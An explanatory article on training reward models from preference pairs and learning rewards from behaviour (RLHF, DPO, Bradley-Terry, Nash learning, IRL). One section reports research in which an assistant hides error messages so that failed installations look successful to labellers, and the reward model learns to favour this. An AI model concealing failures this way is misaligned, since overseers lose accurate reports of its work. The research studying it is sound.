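# Training reward models on preference pairs, and recovering reward from behaviour instead

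## What a reward model is and what it can be learned from

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that estimates how good the response is. Developers of language models use these numbers to train a chatbot, or to choose among several of its outputs. They need reward models because nobody knows how to write "helpful" or "well put" as a formula. For example, they can't grade a condolence letter with a few lines of code, the way they can check a sum.

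Most reward models learn from preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses and a label marking the better one. The label may come from a paid contractor, a user or another AI model. But people also show what they value without labelling anything, such as when they write good answers themselves, when they copy, rewrite or complain about a chatbot's responses, and when they buy or book things elsewhere. Researchers have asked whether a reward model could learn from this behaviour instead of preference pairs, or from both.

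### How preference pairs train a model

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system tries actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt and writes by sampling from that distribution. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) treat the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action, whose only effect is to add that token to the text. Only the reward is missing, and researchers have to build it from data.

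Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds a reward model from human judgments. The best-known case is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues made from OpenAI's GPT-3 in three steps (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

1. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote model answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to reproduce these demonstrations word by word. This took about 13,000 prompts.
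2. Reward fitting. The model produced between four and nine responses to a prompt and a contractor ranked them. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The researchers took the SFT model, swapped its output layer for one that returns a single number, and fitted it to rankings on 33,000 prompts.
3. Optimisation. The policy answered 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and an RL algorithm moved the policy towards answers with higher scores.

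The 36 pairs from one ranking give less information than 36 separate judgments because they all compare the same nine responses. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled such pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they grouped all the pairs from each ranking into one training example.

Fitting scores to labels takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and makes the chance of preferring one response depend only on the difference between two scores. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r$,

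$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. If $y_w$ is the response that the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the other one, the loss for the pair is

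$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

If the preferred response scores 1.5 and the other scores 0.5, the difference is 1. The formula then gives the labeller's choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the labeller had picked the other response, the loss would have been 1.31, and training would have adjusted the scores much more strongly, pulling them together. Adding 10 to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss, because the difference is still 1.

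A reward model trained on preference pairs can add a different constant to its scores for each prompt and fit the data equally well, so the scores have no natural zero. A score of 11.5 shows only how a response compares with other responses to the same prompt, not whether it is good. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero by shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0. The formula that relates scores to choices also simplifies how people behave. If people choose in some other way, the fit will still produce scores, though perhaps not the ones the developer wanted. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula by assuming a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, since people sometimes make mistakes even when one option is plainly better.

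The optimisation step needs a brake. A reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it has seen, and a policy that chases its scores can wander into text where high scores mean nothing. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty (after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are), which charges the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model:

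$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for departing from the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, making a response a hundred times more likely than it was under the reference model lowers its score by 0.1 × ln 100, or 0.46 points. Setting $\beta$ too low makes over-optimisation more likely, in which the learned reward keeps rising while real quality falls.

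There are two common ways to avoid the RL step. Best-of-N leaves the policy alone: it samples N responses, has the reward model score them all and keeps the top one. That is simple, but every answer then costs N generations. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution of the KL-penalised problem above, which is the reference distribution with each response reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. Turned around, that solution expresses the reward through the policy:

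$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses, and nobody can compute it in practice. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only differences, so it cancels. What remains is the earlier loss, with a score $s$ that comes from the policy itself in place of the reward model's:

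$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big), \qquad s(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

To express the example's 73% preference with $\beta = 0.1$, the policy must raise the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Spread over a response of 200 tokens, that is about 5% per token. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as RLHF on summarisation, dialogue and sentiment control, in models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO needs preference pairs, as RLHF does, and makes the same assumption about the people who label them.

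Some newer reward models drop the Bradley-Terry formula. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a technical report from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes a generative reward model, which is a language model that reads two responses, writes out the strengths and weaknesses of each, and then scores and ranks them. An earlier NVIDIA report, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), cites several studies in which such models generalised better than Bradley-Terry ones. NVIDIA still trained its own largely on human comparisons, including votes from Arena, a public site where visitors choose between two chatbots' answers.

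### Why developers settled on comparisons

A contractor could also give each response a mark out of ten, or write the ideal response. Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons to marks because people found them easier to give in some domains, and they proved equally useful for learning. They objected to demonstrations because people can often recognise good behaviour that they cannot produce. For example, it is hard to show a simulated robot with many joints and an inhuman body how to do a backflip, but much easier to judge which of two attempts looks more like one. In the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that telling a good answer from a bad one is also far easier for AI judges than writing a good one.

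In 2017 Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, showed people pairs of video clips from Atari games and simulated robots, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A typical answer took three to five seconds. About an hour of these answers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, and across the experiments people judged less than 1% of what the system did. OpenAI then applied the method to language in *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) and ran into a problem the field still has. The people labelling the models' summaries were told only to check accuracy, and they preferred sentences copied whole from the source, so the models learned to copy.

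For its next project, in 2020, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and supervised them closely. *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, argued that the standard practice of training a model to predict human-written summaries was only a rough proxy for training it to write good ones. OpenAI's own account, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, reports that a 1.3-billion-parameter model that had learned from comparisons outperformed a 12-billion-parameter model that had only imitated Reddit users' summaries. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter version to the Reddit users' own 70% of the time, or 65% after a correction for their tendency to prefer longer summaries. InstructGPT then extended the method from summarization to instructions in general. Labellers preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those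 of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size.

These results don't prove that pairs beat demonstrations, though they are often read that way. The 2020 baseline imitated whatever Reddit users had written. OpenAI acknowledged that, because of the cost, it had not tried spending a similar budget on high-quality demonstrations to train on. InstructGPT's final model was trained on both demonstrations and comparisons, so its lead over the SFT model shows that comparisons add something to demonstrations. The results left open how the two compare at equal cost and whether SFT is the best way to use demonstrations.

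By 2026 developers also had other signals. One is the verifiable reward, which comes from an automatic check such as a unit test or a comparison with a known answer. Another comes from a rubric, a written list of criteria that an AI judge uses to score a response. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training on both as a standard stage of development.

Companies still use human preference pairs, to varying degrees. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports newly collected preference data. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek has moved furthest from this practice. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports replacing conventional reward models with a generative one that works from rubrics and needs very few human annotations. Lambert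 points out that nobody outside the companies knows the overall balance between human and AI labels in the latest models.

### Learning a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward under which observed behaviour would be a good choice. This reverses ordinary RL, which starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. For example, a doctor might answer a patient's question about a painkiller by first asking what other medicines the patient takes. SFT would raise the probability of those words. IRL would look for a reward that scores that answer above the others the doctor could have given, perhaps one that favours checking for interactions before naming a dose. The chief theoretical difficulty with IRL is that many rewards would fit the same behaviour equally well.

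IRL is attractive because a policy with a reward can try answers that no expert wrote and find out how they score. A policy that only copies demonstrations has little guidance in situations they do not cover, and little chance of surpassing them. One practical way to get a reward from demonstrations is to train a discriminator, a classifier that tells demonstrations from the policy's own outputs, and to reward the policy for outputs that the discriminator classifies as demonstrations. Sun and van der Schaar classify IRL and RLHF as closely related. Both learn a reward model because none is given, but IRL learns it from records of behaviour and RLHF from stated preferences.

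"Behaviour" covers at least three kinds of record.

**Demonstrations** are responses or actions from a person or model that the developer treats as an expert. People often produce them specifically to serve as examples, and take care over them. They show what a good response looks like but don't include a bad one for contrast. Developers still pay for them. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, describes using expert human responses to anchor style, because training only on model-written text had tended to produce verbose and formulaic prose.

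**Traces left by users**, or implicit feedback, are signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction that users give without being asked for a rating. A user might copy an answer, edit it, rephrase the question, or complain. These traces cost almost nothing to collect and come from the person who wanted the answer, but they are hard to interpret. For example, someone who copies code may be about to use it, or may want to ask another chatbot what is wrong with it.

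**Choices made in the world** are decisions people make for their own reasons, such as which of ten listed products to buy or which route to drive. Unlike a contractor comparing two paragraphs, the person choosing has to live with the result. But the options usually differ in price or position on the page, and the record may not show which ones the person noticed.

Some of these records can also serve as preference pairs. When a user rewrites a chatbot's draft, the draft and the rewrite form a preference pair that nobody had to label. The image generator Midjourney shows users several pictures for each request, and according to Lambert, companies like it fine-tune their models on which picture the user selects over the others.

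### What each kind of evidence can show

If we assume a model of how people choose, we can work out in theory what unlimited data could and could not determine. For example, no number of preference pairs can fix the zero of the Bradley-Terry scale, which is arbitrary. Such results don't establish that real labellers or users fit the assumed model.

Audits examine the labels themselves. An auditor can have people relabel a sample and count the disagreements (InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time), or test whether a superficial feature, such as length, predicts the winner. Audits can show that a dataset is faulty, and how, but not whether the fault matters, because training may average an error away or amplify it.

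To find out, someone has to train policies that differ only in their feedback and compare the results. These controlled experiments support causal claims, within the limits of their scale and their judges. If the judges share the labellers' tastes, a policy that has only learned those tastes will look better than it is. Ouyang and colleagues partly guarded against this by also using contractors who had supplied no training data. Those contractors preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the labellers who had.

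Studies of recorded conversations involve real users with real needs, but each user saw only one answer, so there is no record of how the same person would have reacted to a different one. A company with a deployed product can work around this by giving different versions to randomly chosen groups of users, which yields results from ordinary use at large scale. But the company chooses what to measure, which may be clicks or return visits, and which results to publish.

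## What preference pairs can and cannot determine in theory

With unlimited preference pairs, a developer would know exactly how often people chose each response in any pair that labellers compared. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, call these frequencies the conditional preference distribution. A reward model fitted to pairs learns only from these frequencies, so more data cannot settle a question that they leave open.

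### What the fitted scores represent

For a given prompt, let $W_{12}$ be the share of the dataset in which response $y_1$ beat response $y_2$, and $W_{21}$ the share in which it lost. The conditional preference distribution is the rate at which $y_1$ won when the two met:

$$\omega_{12} = \frac{W_{12}}{W_{12} + W_{21}}.$$

If $y_1$ won 30 comparisons and lost 10, the rate is 75%. This definition assumes nothing about why people chose as they did. The Bradley-Terry model does, and Pukdee and colleagues prove exactly what. Its scores can reproduce the frequencies if and only if each response has a positive number $h$ whose ratios give the odds of winning:

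$$\frac{W_{12}}{W_{21}} = \frac{h_1}{h_2}.$$

The score is then $\log h$, up to an additive constant, so odds have to multiply. If A beats B two to one and B beats C three to one, A has to beat C six to one, or about 86% of the time. If people choose A over C at any other rate, no Bradley-Terry scores can match all three results.

One way of building a dataset guarantees that the condition holds. Suppose a developer draws every winner from a distribution $p_+$ and every loser from another, $p_-$, and that the two draws are independent once the prompt is fixed. The score is then

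$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}.$$

A response that makes up 6% of the winners and 2% of the losers scores ln 3, or about 1.1. A developer would get data like this by pairing a strong model's answers with a weak model's and always labelling the strong model's answer the winner. The score would then measure how much more likely the strong model was than the weak one to write a given answer, which is a guide to quality only if the strong model is better. A discriminator trained to tell the two models apart would learn the same ratio.

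The independence assumption fails badly when someone creates the preferred response by editing the rejected one, as happens when a developer turns users' rewrites of a chatbot's drafts into preference pairs. Pukdee and colleagues identify this as a case where Bradley-Terry may be the wrong model.

Training produces scores even when no scores can fit people's choice rates. Pukdee and colleagues show that the usual loss equals a constant plus an average KL divergence between those rates and the rates that the scores predict. Training therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model nearest to the data, giving more weight to pairs that labellers compared often. In a simulation with 131,072 pairs that violated the Bradley-Terry assumption, the fitted scores came close to those of this nearest model. But their predicted choice rates were wrong by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points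 for data that satisfied the assumption.

Real datasets are finite, and Pukdee and colleagues identify two quantities that limit what a reward model can learn from them. The margin is the difference between two responses' true scores. If it is large, the fitted scores can be fairly inaccurate and still put the responses in the right order. Connectivity depends on which responses the labellers compared. Suppose they compared A with B, and C with D, but never compared A or B with C or D. Connectivity is then zero, and adding 5 to the scores of both A and B would not change the loss, so the data do not determine whether A is better than C.

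For neural networks, connectivity is defined more generally, by comparing two candidate scoring functions. The amount they disagree on the compared pairs is divided by the amount they disagree on the responses the reward model will have to judge. Connectivity is the smallest value this ratio can take. If it is low, two functions can agree on nearly all the training data and still disagree on the responses to be judged. The bound on the error is proportional to one over the connectivity. In simulations, connectivity fell both when the rejected responses were nearly all bad and when they were nearly all good.

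To test this on real data, Pukdee and colleagues trained small reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions. Two datasets focused on safety had large margins but low connectivity to the test set, and models trained on them reached 74% and 75% accuracy. A third dataset, SHP, had smaller margins but the highest connectivity, and its model reached 78%. The model trained on UltraFeedback's own training pairs did best, at 82%. I would not rely much on the exact pattern, because there were only four datasets and the best model was trained and tested on the same one.

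It is still sensible for labellers to compare responses that resemble the ones the reward model will score. Margins are harder to act on, because nobody knows the true scores in advance.

### How strongly people care

Preference pairs record which response each person prefers, but not by how much, so a reward model fitted to them can score the response with the lower mean value higher. For example, 60% of readers might value response A at 1 and response B, to the same prompt, at 0.8, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. If everyone picks the response they value more, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and its fitted score is higher than B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. But the mean value is 0.60 for A and 0.88 for B, because the majority prefers A only slightly and the minority strongly prefers B.

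*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. A minority may need a grant to afford college. Training on preference pairs from all its users would make the chatbot mention the grants less.

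When people choose inconsistently, their choices can carry some information about how strong their preferences are. Suppose that people in the first example choose by the Bradley-Terry formula instead of always picking their favourite. The 60% value A at 1 and B at 0.8, which is a small difference, so they pick A only 55% of the time. The 40% pick B 73% of the time. B then wins 56% of all comparisons, and the fitted model correctly ranks B above A.

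Choice frequencies indicate the size of a reward difference only when the difference is moderate, because the Bradley-Terry formula gives probabilities close to 0 or 1 for all large differences. Someone who finds a response ten points worse than the alternative rejects it almost every time, and so does someone who finds it a hundred points worse. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) describes a case where 90% of people value a response at 1 and the other 10% find it offensive and value it at −10, while everyone values the alternative at 0.5. The response's mean value is −0.1, lower than the alternative's, but under the Bradley-Terry formula it still wins 56% of the time.

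The same gap in the data makes it hard to weigh a gain on one prompt against a loss on another. A new version of a chatbot might correct a factual error on one prompt and write slightly worse prose on another. If people reliably notice both changes, the pairs record one win and one loss, but not that the factual error matters more. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no algorithm can reliably find the model people like best from such comparisons alone.

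To address this, they collected 25,000 judgments of how much people would pay for responses. Models trained with these judgments scored higher on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard than models trained only on choices. A simpler option is to ask labellers how much better the winning response is. According to *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), researchers working on the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset have tried losses that use the stated strength of preference either to shift the gap between the two responses' scores or to weight the pair.

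Either way, labellers have to answer a harder question, and comparisons were attractive partly because they are easy to answer. The developer also has to assume that one person's numbers mean the same as another's, though a rich person may offer more than a poor one for the same improvement. The mean may also be the wrong target. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

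### How a third response can change the winner

Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Everyone chooses consistently, and labellers compare all three pairs equally often. A majority of 60% therefore prefers A to either alternative, but the Bradley-Terry fit puts B first, with scores of about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C.

| Comparison | People's actual choices | Rate the fitted scores predict |
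|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

These choices break the rule that odds multiply, so no set of scores can match them all exactly. B beats C every time, and the fit can only reflect that by raising B's score, which also raises it relative to A. If the developer removes C, only the comparison between A and B remains, and A comes first. The fit also puts A first if C stays but labellers compare each of the two pairs that include C less than half as often as they compare A with B. The winner therefore depends on which comparisons the developer collected, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

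Siththaranjan and colleagues explain this with a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks candidates by their average share of the vote against each of the others. The averages here are 0.7 for B, 0.6 for A and 0.2 for C. They prove that Bradley-Terry scores follow the Borda order if the data are unlimited and labellers compare all pairs equally often. The theorem covers any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity, instructions or mood.

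If hidden context only adds noise to people's valuations, with the same distribution for every response, the fitted order matches the order of mean values. Otherwise the two orders can differ, even when the majority agrees with the mean on every pair. For example, if 60% of people value A at 10, B at 1 and C at 0, and the rest value A at 0, B at 1 and C at 0.5, then A wins a majority against each alternative and has by far the highest mean, but the fit puts B first. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of mean values from comparisons alone.

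The Borda count is also vulnerable to strategic voting. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would drop to 0.4 and A would win. A group of labellers who understood this could shift the reward model by misreporting their preferences between responses they don't much care about.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a partial fix called distributional preference learning, in which the reward model returns a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide range is a sign that something hidden affects people's judgments. They tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which labellers judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The test used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

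An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25% of these prompts. One distributional model did so on 32%, but this fell to 13% when the researchers scored each response by the bottom 1% of its range. With this cautious scoring, its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. A drawback of cautious scoring is that it penalises any response that people disagree about, including good ones that only a minority wants.

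### Labellers who want different things

A developer might prefer to find the groups behind the disagreement and serve each of them, but this can be impossible with preference pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) considers labellers who each judge one pair and whose rewards are weighted sums of known features. Suppose half of the labellers like jokes and the other half dislike jokes equally strongly. Whatever two responses the developer shows, these preferences cancel out and each response wins 50% of the time. The data would look the same if nobody cared about jokes and everyone chose at random.

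Adding a third response to each comparison makes it possible to distinguish people who choose at random from people split between opposite tastes. If everyone chooses at random among a joking, a neutral and a solemn response, each gets a third of the choices. If instead half the people have a weight of 3 on joking and the other half a weight of −3, the neutral response gets only about 5%, because it is nobody's favourite. Using an earlier theorem from econometrics, Chidambaram and colleagues show that one choice per person among three or more responses is enough to recover the whole distribution of weights, given unlimited people, without a full ranking. The theorem requires that the responses vary enough in every feature and that people's tastes are unrelated to the prompts and responses they see.

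InstructGPT's rankings contained this information about groups, but Ouyang and colleagues did not use it because they fitted a single reward model for everyone. To get this information, a developer who collects only pairs would need labellers to read a third response.

Many pairs from the same person can also reveal that person's weights. But the number of sufficiently different pairs needed grows with the number of weights in the reward model, and a realistic model would have very many weights.

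Chidambaram and colleagues use such data to train a separate policy for each type of labeller. Their algorithm estimates how likely each labeller is to belong to each type, retrains every policy on the pairs weighted by those probabilities, and repeats. A second algorithm then combines the policies into one, and tries to minimise the largest loss for any type compared with having its own policy.

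A test of the identification result used simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice. When users chose between two options, the method predicted the preferences of the two opposites with 52% and 55% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When they chose among three, it reached 58% for both. Training on data with the true types marked gave 76% and 77%. The third option helped, as the theory predicts, but closed less than half of the gap with training on marked types. The method also requires several models instead of one, a guess at the number of types, and a good starting point, since the algorithm can get stuck.

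A 50–50 split may reflect lasting differences between people. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, list two other possible causes: each person may be inconsistent, or people may see a tie and pick at random because the form makes them choose. A developer would want to personalise for lasting differences, average over inconsistent answers, and ask a better question when people see a tie. Saravanan and colleagues prove that a developer cannot use anonymous forced choices to tell these cases apart.

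Separating lasting disagreement between labellers, ties, and inconsistency by individual labellers requires two changes to how labels are collected. The first is to have the same labellers judge a pair twice. The gap between how often two people disagree and how often one person contradicts themselves then measures lasting disagreement. The second is to let labellers abstain, so that the share who do measures ties.

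The method needs more labels on the same question. The simulations in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* used 512 anonymous labels per question, plus up to 64 repeated pairs of labels and 64 labels with the option to abstain. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) note in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that, in practice, often at most one person scores a given response. The method also assumes that a labeller's second answer doesn't depend on the first, so people who remember their first answer will seem to have firmer views than they do.

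### Preferences that form a cycle

People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) say in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that such cycles arise because different attributes decide different comparisons. A reader might choose A over B for its accuracy, B over C for its clarity, and C over A because it is shorter.

A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even if no member's preferences do. Suppose a third of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the vote. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to these votes gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts a 50% split for every pair instead of the actual two-thirds majority.

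One repair is to drop scores and treat training as a game between two policies. Raheja and Pochhi describe Nash learning from human feedback, which they credit to Munos and colleagues. It looks for a policy $\pi^*$ whose responses people prefer at least half the time, whatever policy $\pi$ it plays against:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*,\; y' \sim \pi}\big[P(y \succ y')\big] \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every } \pi.$$

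In the cycle above, the solution gives each of the three responses a third of the time. In the earlier example, where C's presence put B first, the solution always gives A, with or without C, because A beats both B and C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests borrowing other tournament rules, such as the Copeland rule, which ranks each response by how many others it beats.

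The game does not recover the strength of people's preferences. In the earlier example, A has a mean value of 0.60 and B has a mean of 0.88, but A wins 60% of the votes, so Nash learning also picks A. Nash learning still has a better guarantee than RLHF. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the worst-case ratio between the best average utility any policy could achieve and the average utility a training method achieves. It assumes that each person chooses by a Bradley-Terry formula with a sharpness $s$, which is higher when people more reliably pick the response they value more.

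For large $s$, the worst-case ratio for Nash learning is about $s/2$, and no method can guarantee a lower one. For RLHF and DPO, it is at least about $s$. If training limits how far the policy may move from the reference model, the ratio for RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with $s$ or be unbounded, depending on how the developer samples the pairs. These worst-case ratios don't show how much utility is lost with typical users.

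Running the system takes more computation without scores. To choose the best of 16 responses, a developer with a reward model computes 16 scores, whereas comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons. The policy also has to train against an opponent that keeps changing. When preferences form a cycle, the system will, by design, give different answers to users who ask the same question.

### Labellers who write their own prompts

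The repairs so far mostly assume that labellers' tastes are unrelated to the prompts they judge, which is false when users write the prompts themselves. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of doctors and laypeople using a medical chatbot. Doctors ask about more specialised topics, get more technical answers and prefer them. A reward model fitted to these data might learn that people like jargon in answers to specialised questions, and would then poorly serve a layperson who asked one.

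Statisticians call this problem confounding. A hidden factor, here expertise, affects both what people see and how they judge it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat a reward model's task as predicting what a person would have chosen if shown a different prompt and different responses. Recorded choices support such predictions if there is no confounding and every relevant combination of features has some chance of appearing in the data.

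They tested what happens when these conditions fail, using a version of HH-RLHF with synthetic labels added so that each pair had one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. In the most confounded training set, labellers who cared about helpfulness saw only ordinary requests, and labellers who cared about harmlessness saw only attempts to provoke harm. All three reward model designs they tried were less than 55% accurate at predicting each group's choices on the other group's prompts. Accuracy rose as they mixed the prompts between the groups.

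Features of the responses can be confounded in the same way. In another experiment, a simulated labeller gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction-following three quarters. When the two features had a correlation of 0.6 in training, the reward model was 68% accurate on similar data but only 60% accurate on data where the correlation was negative. The actual correlation in UltraFeedback is 0.63. Because the features are not perfectly correlated, more data would eventually fix this problem, unlike the ambiguities described earlier, but it might take a great deal more.

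Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend designed comparisons. A developer can assign prompts to labellers at random, or create responses that differ in only one respect, such as length. With random assignment, the person judging the answer is no longer the person who needed it, which is a drawback when learning from users. Creating the responses takes extra work, and someone has to decide in advance which features to vary.

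Changing the reward model's architecture takes fewer resources but achieves less. The best design in the first experiment had a separate output for each group, and its training discouraged it from using features that revealed a labeller's group. This design improved accuracy on the other group's prompts, but it required knowing what each labeller cared about, which real datasets rarely record.

### Labellers who see only part of the work

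A reward model can learn the wrong reward if the labeller cannot see everything the system did, even when there is only one labeller, with stable preferences and randomly assigned prompts. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs software and shows the user a log. A failed installation produces an error message in the log unless the assistant has added a command that hides errors. A user who sees no error may assume that nothing went wrong and prefer that log to one that shows the error.

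Lang and colleagues model the labeller as comparing expected rewards, given a belief about what probably happened. The reward model then learns how good the work looks, even with unlimited data and no over-optimisation. DPO has the same problem because it learns from the same choices. They prove that if the policy that looks best is not the best one, it must have at least one of two faults. One is deceptive inflation, where the policy makes people overestimate its work more than the best policy would. The other is overjustification, where it sacrifices real value to avoid being underestimated, as when an assistant prints a long, tedious log to prove that it installed everything. The proof assumes that the same events always give the labeller the same view.

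Telling the learning algorithm what the labeller saw and believed is sometimes enough to recover the right reward. In other cases it isn't, because the labeller can't judge two outcomes separately if they look identical. Suppose a log shows a successful installation, and the labeller thinks it equally likely that error messages were on or off. If success is worth 6 with messages on and 2 with messages off, the labeller's choices determine only the average, 4. Values of −2 with messages on and 10 with messages off fit those choices equally well, and a policy trained on them would learn to hide errors.

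A learner that knew the labeller's beliefs found the best policy in three of four small simulated cases, while standard RLHF found it in none. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the data still left the reward ambiguous. They also show that when no such ambiguity remains, small mistakes about the labeller's beliefs cause only small errors in the reward. Those beliefs are hard to find out, since they differ between people and nobody holds a belief about every detail of a computer's state.

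*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests a simpler approach for cases where the reward model understands the visible material no better than the labeller does. The developer trains the reward model only on what the labeller saw, rather than on the full record, so that it doesn't learn to associate the labeller's approval with events the labeller knew nothing about. The reward model might then score full records sensibly, though the paper offers this only as a theoretical possibility. The paper also mentions two other options. Developers could pay for some evaluations in which the labeller inspects everything, and combine them with cheaper ones. Or labellers could question the system about what it did, which would help only if they could get truthful answers.

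## What observed behaviour can and cannot determine in theory

Records of behaviour, like preference pairs, cannot uniquely determine a reward. With unlimited records, a developer would know a person's policy exactly, meaning the probability of each action in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from that policy, but very different rewards can lead to the same policy.

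### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

The simplest assumption linking reward to behaviour is that people do whatever gets them the most reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, made this assumption and worked out the full set of rewards that fit a given policy. The set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because all actions are then equally good and any behaviour is optimal. A doctor who asks about other medicines before naming a dose could be avoiding drug interactions or might just like asking questions, and the zero reward would also fit this behaviour.

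Ng and Russell therefore needed rules for choosing among the candidates. One was to prefer rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin, which excludes the zero reward. Another, according to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, was to prefer rewards that are non-zero in only a few states. These rules produce an answer, but the researcher chooses them, and a person may well care a little about many things, contrary to the second rule.

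Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead assumed that people choose imperfectly, and that better options are exponentially more likely. If a driver can take several paths $\zeta$ to a destination, and a path's total reward is $r(\zeta)$, then

$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{r(\zeta)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{r}$ over all the paths. The name comes from the way they derived the formula. Many distributions over paths match the average features of the observed trips, and this one has the highest entropy, so it builds in no further preferences. The zero reward now makes a prediction, which is that drivers take all paths equally often. Anyone with visible habits refutes it.

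Ziebart and colleagues learned a reward from GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The reward was a weighted sum of 22 features, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. Training raised a feature's weight if real trips contained more of it than the model predicted, lowered the weight if they contained less, and stopped when the two matched. On trips kept out of training, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72% for a model that assumed drivers took the fastest route.

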